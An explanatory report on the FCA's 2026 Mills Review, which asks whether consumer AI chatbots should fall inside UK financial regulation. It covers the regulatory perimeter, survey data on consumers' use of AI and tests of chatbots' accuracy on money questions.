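# The Mills Review's case for bringing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under UK financial regulation

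## How UK financial regulation decides who it covers

On 6 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms in the UK treat their customers, published *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a report by its outgoing executive director, Sheldon Mills. The first of its seven recommendations is that the FCA examine, within three to six months, the effects of general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these tools for decisions about savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, but the tools operate outside financial regulation. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's answer may have no formal way to complain, whereas a regulated adviser's client can go to an ombudsman.

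The Mills Review (the Review) proposed an inquiry and some powers that the FCA might ask for later. It did not recommend regulating AI models now, and the law firm Skadden reads it the same way in its briefing *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The questions such an inquiry would have to settle depend on how British law decides who counts as a provider of financial services.

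### Who draws the boundary

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. The FCA enforces this boundary, but Parliament and the Treasury set it. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 leaves the list of covered activities to the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, which writes and amends it by order. The FCA authorises firms (jointly with the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority for banks and insurers), writes the detailed rules they must follow, and supervises them. It also publishes its interpretation of the boundary in the Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG). The FCA can change that manual itself, but it must persuade the Treasury to add a new activity to the list.

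The full route can be slow. Parliament widened the Act's definition of an investment to include cryptoassets, a change dated August 2023 in the notes to *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 22* (2000). The Treasury's order naming seven cryptoasset activities followed in February 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2026) summary of the FCA's latest report on the perimeter.

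The FCA updates that report every year, and its chief executive then discusses the gaps with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, a junior minister. The minutes of their April 2026 meeting (HM Treasury, 2026) show the kind of issues they discuss. "Buy now, pay later" credit was due to come under FCA oversight on 15 July, and the FCA also wanted to oversee investment consultants, who advise pension schemes and other institutions. The chief executive raised the speed of AI adoption too, more than two months before the Review appeared, and the minister agreed that the two bodies should work together to understand its effect on the perimeter. Nothing obliges the FCA to ask for a change, and in October 2026 it said that it would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

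### A test of activities

Under section 19 of the Act, which opens *Part II Regulated And Prohibited Activities*, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, or purport to, unless they are authorised or exempt. Lawyers call this the general prohibition. One common way to be exempt is to act as the appointed representative of an authorised firm. Breaching the prohibition is a crime, and the FCA's *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The law firm Blake Morgan warns that agreements an unauthorised business makes can also be unenforceable.

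Everything then hangs on what a regulated activity is. Section 22 of the Act builds the definition from parts. In the usual case there must be an activity of a kind that the Treasury has specified, such as advising, arranging deals or managing assets, and it must relate to an investment of a kind that the Treasury has also specified, such as shares or a pension. The person must also carry on the activity "by way of business". All of these conditions have to hold together. A man who tells his brother-in-law over dinner to buy shares in a supermarket chain is advising on a specified investment, but not as a business. A dealer who charges clients for advice on which antique clocks will rise in value is running a business, but clocks are not on the Treasury's list. Neither needs the FCA's permission. (A few activities count without any investment in the picture, among them administering a financial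 benchmark and managing compensation claims. The Treasury's order also attaches exclusions to particular activities, so that a person can fit the description and still fall outside.)

Whether someone needs financial permission depends on the activity, regardless of who performs it. Mills says the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or "even a dentist" performs it. A dental practice needs no financial permission to fill a tooth, but it may well need one to introduce patients to a lender so that they can pay for implants in instalments. The tools a firm uses do not matter either. A company that gives investment advice through software faces the same test as one that gives it in person.

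One advantage of this design is that it can cover new products without new law. Prediction markets, which let people bet on future events, are a recent example. According to the minutes from HM Treasury, the FCA currently thinks the financial versions of these products offer only binary options. These are all-or-nothing bets that it has permanently banned firms from selling to retail customers, so the existing ban applies. Cryptoassets and "buy now, pay later" credit, however, had to take the longer route through government. A newcomer to finance may therefore be inside the perimeter from the day it launches, or stay outside for years until the Treasury acts, depending on how closely its business matches definitions that officials wrote for other products.

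"By way of business" is the vaguest of those words. Mills takes the phrase to mean acting continuously and for commercial purposes, which is a serviceable summary, though lawyers find the question harder. Writing about private loans, the barristers of Gough Square Chambers (2023) explain that the lending must itself have the characteristics of a business. A furniture maker that lends money once to a struggling supplier may be lending in the course of its furniture business without being in the business of lending. They add that the FCA thinks no single factor is likely to be conclusive in borderline cases. For some activities, a separate Treasury order sets out circumstances in which a person does or does not meet the condition, according to its explanatory note, reproduced by the law-reporting body ICLR.

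The barristers' distinction between the two phrases also matters for the Act's second restriction, which covers financial promotions. A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, and it need only be made "in the course of business", the wider of the two phrases. In principle, a company could fall outside the general prohibition because it is not in the business of advising, and still be subject to the rules on promotions.

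### Information, guidance, advice

Advising is the listed activity that people outside the industry most often come close to carrying out, because so much ordinary talk about money resembles it. The advice/guidance boundary separates regulated advice from the rest. Mills describes regulated advice as involving a personal recommendation based on someone's individual circumstances, while guidance supplies information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation. A personal recommendation is the typical form of regulated advice, but the legal definition also covers other forms.

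About 7 million UK adults hold £10,000 or more in cash and may be missing out by not investing, according to FCA figures reported in *FCA sets out timeline for targeted support introduction* (Jones, 2025). One of them might be a 45-year-old woman with £20,000 in a savings account. If she reads on a website that a stocks and shares ISA, a type of tax-free account, can hold funds and company shares, and that their value can fall, she has received information. An online guide then asks whether she has expensive debts and enough cash for emergencies, and explains that people who have dealt with both often compare bonds with share funds next. This is guidance, because it narrows her options but leaves the choice to her.

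If instead she sees a financial adviser, the adviser will ask about her income, her mortgage, her tax position, when she hopes to retire and how she would feel about losing a fifth of the money. The adviser then tells her to put £12,000 into a named fund and keep the rest in cash. This is a personal recommendation, which is what most people mean by "financial advice". Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to Mills.

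Targeted support is a new option between generic guidance and individualised advice (Freshfields, 2026). It lets an authorised firm make suggestions designed for a group of customers with common characteristics. The woman's bank might define a group of customers who have held more than £10,000 in cash for over a year, own no investments and show no sign of problem debt. Once the bank has established that she belongs to that group, it could suggest a particular low-cost fund that it has judged suitable for the group. It must be open that it has not worked out what is best for her individually.

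Targeted support also shows how the FCA and the government divide the work of regulation. The FCA published near-final rules on 11 December 2025 but could not make them final until the government had turned targeted support into a specified activity, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* explained. The FCA's board made the final rules on 26 February 2026. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) gives 2 March as the date from which firms could apply for permission and 6 April as the start of the regime.

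Targeted support covers only investment products and pensions, as Hogan Lovells notes, so a bank cannot use it to steer a customer towards a mortgage or out of debt. Take-up also began slowly. The FCA has said that at least 18 million people could be offered extra help over a decade, but a freedom of information request showed only 19 firms using its pre-application service in January 2026, according to Panayi (2026), in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live*. The regime was three months old when the Review came out in July, and it was too early to know how much of the gap it would fill.

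### What a customer gains inside the perimeter

Suppose the fund the bank suggested was a poor fit, and the woman loses money. Because the bank is an authorised firm, she has several protections, some of which applied before anything went wrong.

The FCA's broadest rule on how authorised firms treat retail customers is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for them. Firms must design services around the needs of the people they are meant for, offer fair value, communicate so that customers can make informed decisions, and provide usable support afterwards. More specific rules apply alongside the Duty. An adviser who makes a personal recommendation on an investment must meet detailed suitability requirements, and the FCA's Handbook has separate provisions for mortgage advice and debt counselling.

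Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are personally accountable for their areas of an authorised firm, so the FCA can ask a particular executive what went wrong. Mills reports that no firm that responded to the Review argued for changing this model, although many were working out how to comply with it as they automate more. At the April 2026 meeting, the FCA's chief executive pointed out that the regime does not apply to every type of firm inside the perimeter, and suggested that the government consider extending it.

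The most tangible benefit for the customer is redress without the cost of suing the bank. She complains first to the bank. If it rejects the complaint or takes too long, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms, is free for consumers, and can order a firm to pay. If the firm has collapsed and cannot pay, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may compensate her. Both have limits on what they cover, and neither provides compensation merely because an investment fell in value.

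Outside the perimeter, she loses these protections. An unauthorised provider owes her no Consumer Duty and has no senior manager answerable to the FCA, and she generally cannot take it to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. She can still rely on the ordinary law, and Mills accepts that consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases. But Mills also cites a 2025 report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The report found that the effectiveness of consumer protection law for AI can depend on the context and may need further scrutiny. In practice, she would have to pursue the company herself, in court if it would not settle.

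The FCA also has less power over people and firms it doesn't regulate. It has had trouble for years with "finfluencers", people who promote investments on social media, some of them fraudulently. It can name bad actors on a public warning list, but its chief executive told the minister in April that it cannot force a platform to take their posts down.

### The model and the product

What it would mean to bring an AI tool inside the perimeter depends partly on the distinction between a large language model and a consumer product. A large language model is a statistical program, trained on text, that produces an answer to whatever a user types. A consumer product is what a company builds around a model and offers to the public. It includes the app, the standing instructions that shape the answers, any memory of past conversations, any link to a bank account, the warnings on the screen, and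 the way the company makes money. ChatGPT is a product that runs on OpenAI's models. Anthropic and Google use the names Claude and Gemini for both their models and their apps, which makes the two easy to confuse. The Review does not consistently separate them either. It recommends a review of "general-purpose LLMs outside the perimeter", but its examples are the consumer tools.

Under the FCA's position as of October 2026, the same AI model can be treated differently depending on the product built on it. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulator's remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A developer's chatbot for everyday tasks would therefore be outside the remit even if people occasionally asked it about ISAs, but a start-up's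 app that used the same model only to recommend pensions would probably be inside. If a bank rents the model to build a savings assistant, the bank is still the authorised firm, and the FCA holds it responsible for AI services that third parties supply, according to the same article.

The general prohibition applies to persons, a term that includes companies, so a company can be authorised for something it does with a model, but the model itself cannot. The obvious company to authorise is the one that deals with the customer, because it decides what the customer sees. Mills expects that control of the customer-facing layer could become a major source of market power, because its owner could influence which financial products are visible and how they rank.

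Regulators could instead focus on the model developers and cloud companies that supply everyone else. The concern there is that if many banks depend on one model, an outage or security breach at its provider could hit all of them at once. The UK already has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system. But rules on a general-purpose model would also affect every product built on it, including those unrelated to finance, and would have to keep up with new releases. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, and hundreds of smaller variants, between late 2025, when work on the Review began, and its publication in July 2026.

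## How the review was set up and what it learned about consumers, January to June 2026

When the FCA's Board commissioned the Review in late 2025, the regulator had already decided against a rulebook for AI. It expected its existing, technology-neutral rules, such as the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, to deal with many of the risks. *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the engagement paper that invited outside views, confirmed that the FCA planned no extra regulations. The regulator focused on helping firms test AI safely, through a test environment supported by the chipmaker Nvidia and its own AI Live Testing service.

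The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought this too passive. It began an inquiry in February 2025 and published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January 2026. The MPs feared that the regulators were exposing the public and the financial system to harm, according to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. They urged the FCA and the Bank of England to give up a "wait and see" approach and start running AI-specific stress tests, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported. They also asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers should understand the systems they are responsible for. Those requests mostly concerned firms that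 the FCA already supervises, so meeting them would not have settled what to do about ChatGPT.

The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank all rejected the "wait and see" label in their April replies. They said that existing frameworks already cover AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

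### Mills and the engagement paper

The Review opened a week after the MPs' report but was not a response to it. Purkess (2025), in *FCA consumers and competition head departing to lead review on AI*, had already reported on 24 November 2025 that Sheldon Mills was stepping down and would lead the work. Mills joined the FCA in 2018 and had held his post since 2020. Nazir, in *FCA executive Sheldon Mills to depart*, lists the Consumer Duty and competition policy among his responsibilities.

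The FCA thought its frameworks could cope with how firms were using AI at the time, but the Board asked Mills to look further ahead, at how advances in AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. By then AI might be choosing and buying products for people as well as explaining them. Mills knew the rules well and had a stake in them. He writes in the foreword that he is proud to have helped build the FCA's outcomes-based approach. He would not be at the FCA to carry out his recommendations, and he left decisions on them to the Board and executives.

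In its engagement paper, the FCA invited views from 27 January to 24 February 2026 on four themes: the future of AI technology, its effect on markets and firms, consumer trends, and the future approach to regulation. Wholesale markets and wider social effects such as job losses were out of scope except where they affected retail finance. The FCA called it premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law, but Mills also asked respondents whether AI systems could offer services "functionally equivalent to regulated activities" from outside the regulatory perimeter, and how much business might move there.

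Mills received 140 written responses, and his team held meetings, panels and roundtables. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) submitted its response on 3 March, a week after the deadline, and asked for consumers' voices to be central to how financial firms use AI. Respondents broadly supported the existing framework, but most regulated firms complained that AI companies outside it could compete with them under lighter rules.

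Some of the most direct evidence of harm came from the responses. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told Mills of people who had made poor financial decisions after AI gave them inaccurate or incomplete answers. Debt advisers described clients who had first consulted a general-purpose AI tool, received incorrect information, and then needed redirecting to a safer option. These accounts show that such harm happens but not how often, and Mills needed a survey to learn how the wider public behaved.

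### The focus groups and the survey

FCA researchers began with eight focus groups in London and Leeds between 10 and 18 March 2026. They recruited people of different ages, with varying financial confidence and familiarity with technology, and showed them examples of possible future services. Most were open to AI that explains or compares, but wary of AI that acts alone. "At the end of the day, it's my decision," one participant said. Many assumed that safeguards were already in place, despite knowing little about what the FCA regulates. Eight groups are too few to measure how common these views are, but they helped the Review team design the survey.

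The polling company Yonder then questioned 5,026 people online between 21 and 29 April. Everyone in the sample had a day-to-day bank account, as 98% of UK adults do. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability to match the population. The full results are in Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which the FCA published separately from the Review.

With a sample of this size, the margin of error is at most about 1.4 percentage points on questions that everyone answered. That figure assumes a random sample, but the respondents came from a panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys. They may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, in which case the survey somewhat overstates how many people use AI. A quota for internet ability only partly corrects for this.

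### How many people use AI for money decisions

Two-thirds of respondents (67%) use AI for some purpose, but far fewer use it for their finances. Yonder asked whether people currently used "an AI-enabled tool to assist you with, or do, tasks" in areas such as budgeting, savings, pensions and tax. Of the 92% who did at least one of these tasks, 16% used AI to do so. Of the 69% who had shopped for, taken out or switched a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help.

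Mills estimates from the 16% figure that about 9 million adults already put financial questions to general-purpose AI apps. The estimate can be reconstructed from another FCA figure, which equates a fifth of adults with 11 million people. That implies about 55 million adults, 16% of whom is just under 9 million. But Yonder's 16% is a share of the 92% who did a financial task, so it is 14.7% of all adults (0.16 × 0.92), or about 8 million people. Counting everyone who used AI for either a task or a product gives 900 of 5,026 respondents, which is 18%, or about 10 million people.

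Nine million is therefore a reasonable round figure for the number of adults who use AI in their finances. It is less reliable as a count of people who use ChatGPT and similar apps for this, because the question covered any "AI-enabled tool", and a person who uses only their bank's own assistant could have said yes. Mills also equates the 16% of adults with 28% of AI users, which does not fit the other numbers. If 67% of adults use AI, 28% of them would be 19% of adults. The Yonder/FCA report gives 23% as the share of AI users who use it for financial tasks.

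Most of these people use AI to digest information. Among those who used it for financial tasks, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify something. But 61% also had it suggest what they should do, based on information they supplied. A meeting with a financial adviser runs in much the same way, so this figure matters more to the perimeter question than the total number of users. About a quarter (24%) had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, which comes to between 3% and 4% of all adults. A further question asked whether people would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 13% of all respondents said yes. (One passage of the Review attaches the 13% to people who already use AI for finance. The figure for that group is 36%.)

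Yonder also asked people who had used AI while shopping for a product what they did next. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% said they had compared the AI's advice with other information, between 14% and 25% said they had followed its suggestion, and no more than 6% said they had ignored it. People could give more than one answer, so some of those who followed the suggestion may also have checked it. The results suggest that few users leave the decision entirely to AI, but they are self-reported, and a "comparison" could mean anything from detailed research to a quick look at one bank's website.

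### Which products people use it for

Products vary widely around the 17% average. The table shows what share of adults had shopped for, taken out or switched each product in the past year, and how many of those people used AI to help. The first two columns of figures come from Yonder/FCA, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Product | Adults who shopped for it | Of those, used AI | Likely range (95%) | Share of all adults who used AI for it |
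|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt advice | 2% | 45% | 35–55% | 1% |
| Investing in shares, funds or similar | 10% | 34% | 30–38% | 3% |
| Pensions or retirement savings | 5% | 29% | 23–35% | 1% |
| Motor finance | 4% | 25% | 19–31% | 1% |
| Current accounts | 19% | 21% | 18–24% | 4% |
| Mortgages or other property finance | 6% | 18% | 14–22% | 1% |
| Credit cards | 19% | 18% | 16–20% | 3% |
| Savings accounts | 32% | 15% | 13–17% | 5% |
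| Pet insurance | 9% | 15% | 12–18% | 1% |
| Other credit or loans | 3% | 11% | 6–16% | under 1% |
| Home insurance | 31% | 8% | 7–9% | 2% |
| Vehicle insurance | 37% | 8% | 7–9% | 3% |

The debt advice figure is the most striking in the table and also the least precise. Only 2% of the sample, about 100 people, had sought debt advice, and around 45 of them had used AI. The standard margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.45 and n at 100, that is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 35% and 55%. This range is itself approximate, because the published 2% is rounded and could represent anywhere from about 75 to 125 people.

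The survey shows that people use AI much more often for debt advice and investing than for car insurance. The Yonder/FCA report plausibly suggests that this is because people often want expert guidance on debt, investments and pensions, and AI lets them ask questions whenever they like. The survey can't firmly establish that AI is more common in debt advice than in investing, since the two ranges overlap. The level of use depends on how the activity is described. Mills reports that 45% of people who sought debt advice used AI, compared with only 17% of those who manage debts as part of their everyday finances.

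The ranking changes when use is measured across all adults. About 5% of adults used AI to help with a savings account, against about 1% for debt advice, because so many more people open savings accounts. The typical person who consults AI about a financial product is therefore choosing something fairly routine. The smaller group who ask about debt or pensions have more to lose from a bad answer. Someone with rent arrears could lose their home by following a chatbot's suggestion to pay off a credit card first, whereas a poor choice of savings account usually costs some interest.

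### What people meant by trust

According to the Review's summary, around 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. The figure comes from a slightly different question, in which Yonder asked how far people felt that "AI-enabled tools like ChatGPT etc. provide reliable financial information or advice". Only 1% chose "completely reliable", and the other 25% chose "somewhat reliable". More people (36%) thought the tools unreliable, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Someone who has found ChatGPT good at explaining what an ISA is could reasonably answer "somewhat reliable" without meaning to let it choose one for them, so the 26% doesn't measure how many people would act on a chatbot's recommendation.

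Views on AI's reliability varied with experience and age. Among the 900 people who had used AI for their finances, 57% thought it reliable. The share was 37% among 25- to 34-year-olds and 12% among those aged 75 or over.

Other answers show that people trust AI for some things more than others. Of those who had used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly and 71% to give useful guidance. Only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information, and 21% to handle personal information responsibly. A user who checks the answers can still value a clear explanation from a source that is sometimes wrong. The survey measured people's impressions of accuracy, not how accurately chatbots answer money questions.

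An earlier survey found more outright distrust. FIS, which sells technology to financial firms, polled 2,000 UK adults and found that 33% had no trust at all in generative AI, according to Financial IT's *Banks Must Educate As They Innovate* (2025). In the Yonder/FCA survey, 17% did not trust AI tools at all to provide accurate information. Yonder asked specifically about accuracy, which may explain part of the gap, and views may also have changed between the polls. Both surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of the public does not trust these tools at all, so the Review's figures on enthusiasm describe only part of the population.

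### What protection people think they have

Yonder asked respondents to imagine that they had turned to a general-purpose tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for advice on how to invest, and asked what they could do to put things right if something went wrong. Respondents could answer that they had a right to complain and the firm must consider the complaint fairly, that they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, that neither was true, or that they didn't know.

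The FCA treats these tools as outside the perimeter, so it counts "none of these" as the correct answer. Forty percent of respondents chose it, 21% chose one or both of the protections that do not apply, and 39% did not know. Most of those who did not answer correctly were therefore unsure about their rights rather than mistaken.

The 900 people who had used AI for their finances were no more likely than the whole sample to give the correct answer (39%), but 41% of them believed in at least one protection that does not apply, almost twice the overall share. The margin of error for a group this size is about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This result supports concern about the perimeter more than the 40% headline does, because the mistaken belief is more common among the people most likely to need redress after following a chatbot's answer.

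The survey does not show that the mistaken belief causes people to use AI. Someone might start using ChatGPT for convenience and think about the Ombudsman only when a pollster asks. Some people may also have answered correctly more from pessimism than from knowledge, since a person who expects no help from anyone would choose "none of these" too. The list also left out the ordinary courts, where a user might still have a claim.

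### Four attitude groups

Mills divides consumers into four groups by how confident they feel about using AI and by whether they trust it to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid misleading them. Mills treats the second measure as a sign of how well people understand AI's limits.

The largest group, the "sceptics" (43%), have little confidence and little trust, and use AI sparingly. The "cautious" (31%) are comfortable with the technology but doubt its answers and want to be able to reach a human. The "optimists" (19%) are confident and trusting. They use AI often and are comfortable with it in financial decisions. Mills worries that they underestimate the risks. The smallest group, the "over reliant" (7%), are unsure of their own ability to use AI but inclined to believe what it produces.

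The last two groups make up about a quarter of adults. A separate comparison in the Yonder/FCA report suggests why they matter. Among people who use AI at least monthly, 39% of those who trusted it on either count thought they would have a route to complain if its financial advice went wrong, compared with 18% of those who trusted it on neither.

The sceptics and the cautious may be less well informed than they look, because Mills infers their awareness of AI's limits from their distrust. Someone who has never used ChatGPT and dislikes the idea of it counts as aware. The two groups make up 74% of the total, but only 56% of respondents said they did not trust AI to admit when it doesn't know something, so many of the others in these groups probably answered "don't know". The groups give a rough picture of attitudes, but they don't measure how many people could spot a wrong answer.

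### Whether people would let AI act for them

Yonder tested how far people would go beyond asking an AI questions by describing services that do not yet exist in this form. Each respondent saw one of five sets of services, which covered moving money between accounts, switching products, insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. Each set had three versions. In the first, an AI looks at the customer's finances and makes suggestions. In the second, it can also act, but must ask permission each time. In the third, it acts by itself within instructions given in advance and tells the customer afterwards.

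Yonder then asked how likely people would be to "use something like this, if it were available to you now". The share who said they definitely or probably would fell from 36% for the first version to 30% for the second and 20% for the third. Among people who had used AI, the figures were 48%, 40% and 28%. For the most independent version, insurance was the most popular use, at 24%, and moving money between accounts was the least popular, at 16%. People Yonder classed as financially vulnerable were more willing than average to let AI act alone (28%), even though many would find it harder to recover from a costly mistake.

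The FCA presented the overall 20% as 11 million adults who were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. Only 4% of respondents said they would "definitely" use it, and the other 16% said "probably". Another 68% said they would not use it, including 41% who said they definitely would not. Respondents could also say "probably" without handing over a password or risking any savings. The descriptions referred to "an AI" without naming a provider, a price or any right to compensation. A respondent may have pictured their own bank's app, which would be inside the regulatory perimeter, or ChatGPT, which would not. The 20% is therefore better evidence that people are curious about delegating to AI than that they want an unregulated product.

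The Yonder/FCA report suggests that reluctance could also fade as people become familiar with AI, because existing users are more open to it. Familiarity may explain that openness, but people who liked the idea of AI in the first place would also have tried it early. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to follow the same people over several years, or to watch what they do once banks and AI companies offer these services.

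Most respondents were highly concerned about misuse of data (68%), lack of protection if something went wrong (67%) and a few large companies gaining too much power over people's finances (65%). They were also asked to pick up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their money. The most popular choice was clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%), followed by a proven record of accuracy (30%). Only 21% chose saving a significant amount of money, and 24% chose none of the options.

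## How good chatbots' answers to money questions have been

Yonder's survey recorded how accurate people think AI is. Consumer bodies, academics and FCA staff have tested its accuracy by asking the models money questions and marking the answers. The results matter because the case for bringing chatbots within the regulatory perimeter depends partly on whether wrong answers cost people money. AI companies replace their models every few months, so each result describes a tool as it was on the date given.

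### Factual mistakes

Which? has run two tests of AI tools the public uses. In September 2025 it asked six of them 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that Which? experts marked 228 responses for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. In a second test, published after the Review came out in July 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions and marked the answers on five similar criteria. The table shows the scores out of 100, with the 2025 figures taken from TechRound.

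| Tool | Overall, September 2025 (40 questions, four subjects) | Overall, 2026 (15 money questions) | Accuracy alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 55 | not tested | not tested |

All five tools that were tested twice scored lower the second time, but the questions were different, so the fall doesn't show that the tools got worse. The accuracy score is an average of marks, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. An answer with one outdated tax rate could earn most of the marks and still mislead the reader. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. OpenAI said that its own testing of ChatGPT, with the search function switched on, gave different results. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-5,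 its default model at the time of the first test, and GPT-5.5, which it cited in reply to the second, so neither ChatGPT score describes the current product.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. In 2025 the researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The real allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot explained how to invest the full £25,000 without correcting the planted error. The cost would probably be small: if the extra £5,000 earned 4% interest and lost its tax exemption, a basic-rate taxpayer with no other allowance to use would owe £40 a year.

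In the 2026 test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The higher rate for shares rose from 20% to 24% that month, so an investor paying that rate on a taxable gain of £10,000 would have expected to owe £2,000 but actually owed £2,400. The wrong answer could have led someone to sell. ChatGPT listed a savings product that does not exist.

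A mistake about travel insurance could be much more expensive. When researchers asked without saying they were in the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini told them that insurers look back 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period might not declare last year's heart trouble, and the insurer might then refuse to pay for hospital treatment abroad.

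The tools did best on questions with answers that are easy to find online, such as how equity release works and how much the state pension is worth. Consistent with this, FCA staff asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, to define financial terms in simple language, and colleagues rated most of the answers as accurate (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, *Money Talks*, 2025). Between 82% and 96% of the accuracy ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, depending on the model and the instructions (annexes, *Money talks*, 2025). One flawed answer gave an example implying that a lender always seizes the car when a borrower defaults on a car loan, which might lead a borrower to give up a car they could have kept.

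Neither Which? test included Claude, but PsyFi Money, a comparison site with a commercial interest in the subject, tested it alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT scored 82, Claude 72 and Gemini 54, according to DIGIT, whereas Which? in 2026 put Gemini first and ChatGPT joint last. Rankings evidently depend heavily on the questions and the marking. Claude also wrongly described the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA when asked how novices could buy cryptocurrency most safely in 2026. A beginner who believed this could have risked money expecting protection that didn't exist.

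Users would be safer if the chatbots made clear when they had no reliable answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions about British government policy and services, with answers drawn from the government's website. Researchers at the Open Data Institute compared these answers with those of models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Many responses were correct, but Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported that the models attempted every question and rarely admitted to not knowing.

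According to Briefly's undated summary, *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly*, the New York Times had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok work out US tax returns, and all four got the amount owed wrong, by more than $2,000 on average. Filling in a tax return takes far more exact calculation than most questions people ask a chatbot, so that figure is weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are in a typical conversation.

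### Advice on how to invest

Reasonable advisers disagree about how much of a client's savings to put in shares, so researchers can't mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong as they can with a question about the ISA allowance. They have instead examined whether chatbots' recommendations depend on the facts that ought to matter, such as age, income and when the client will need the money.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, and asked each model to build a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the portfolios from the clients' details, to measure how much weight each detail carried. For most of the GPT models, clients' own descriptions of their appetite for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income for very little.

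Ross and Lo measure how concentrated the weight is by squaring each factor's proportion of it and adding the results. The index is 1 if a single factor decides everything and close to 0 if many factors count equally. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares it was 0.78, about what one factor with 88% of the weight would produce alone (0.88² = 0.77). The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly. OpenAI has since replaced all four models, but later work found that newer ones still respond strongly to the same answer.

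Chatbots' advice on how much to invest in stocks depends heavily on the appetite for risk a person reports, and people don't reliably know their own. When a national American survey asked 3,712 households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, 41% gave a different answer the second time. For *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues asked seven models what share of their financial assets 800 of these households should put into stocks. They sent each household's profile twice, once with each risk answer and otherwise unchanged. Where the household's answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by at most 4.2 points.

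Suppose the 45-year-old with £20,000 in savings calls herself cautious on Monday and average on Friday. A 30-percentage-point change in the recommended allocation would move £6,000 between shares and safer assets. If share prices then fell by a fifth, the riskier advice would leave her £1,200 worse off, though she would do better with it if prices rose. Bakshi and colleagues make clear that they measured recommendations, not harm.

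Advice should respond to a client's attitude to risk, so some of this movement is justified. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much, using a standard method for noisy measurements. The correlation between the two answers (ρ) was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth explained 21% of the variation in the answer (R² = 0.21). An adviser should therefore act on (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79, or about a third, of any change in the answer. Discounting the answers accordingly would have made the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller, assuming that the advice each model gives when told the answer is very reliable reflects how it really treats risk.

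A simpler remedy is to check with the client. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer. The October 2026 study tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. That makes it one of the most current studies here, although OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

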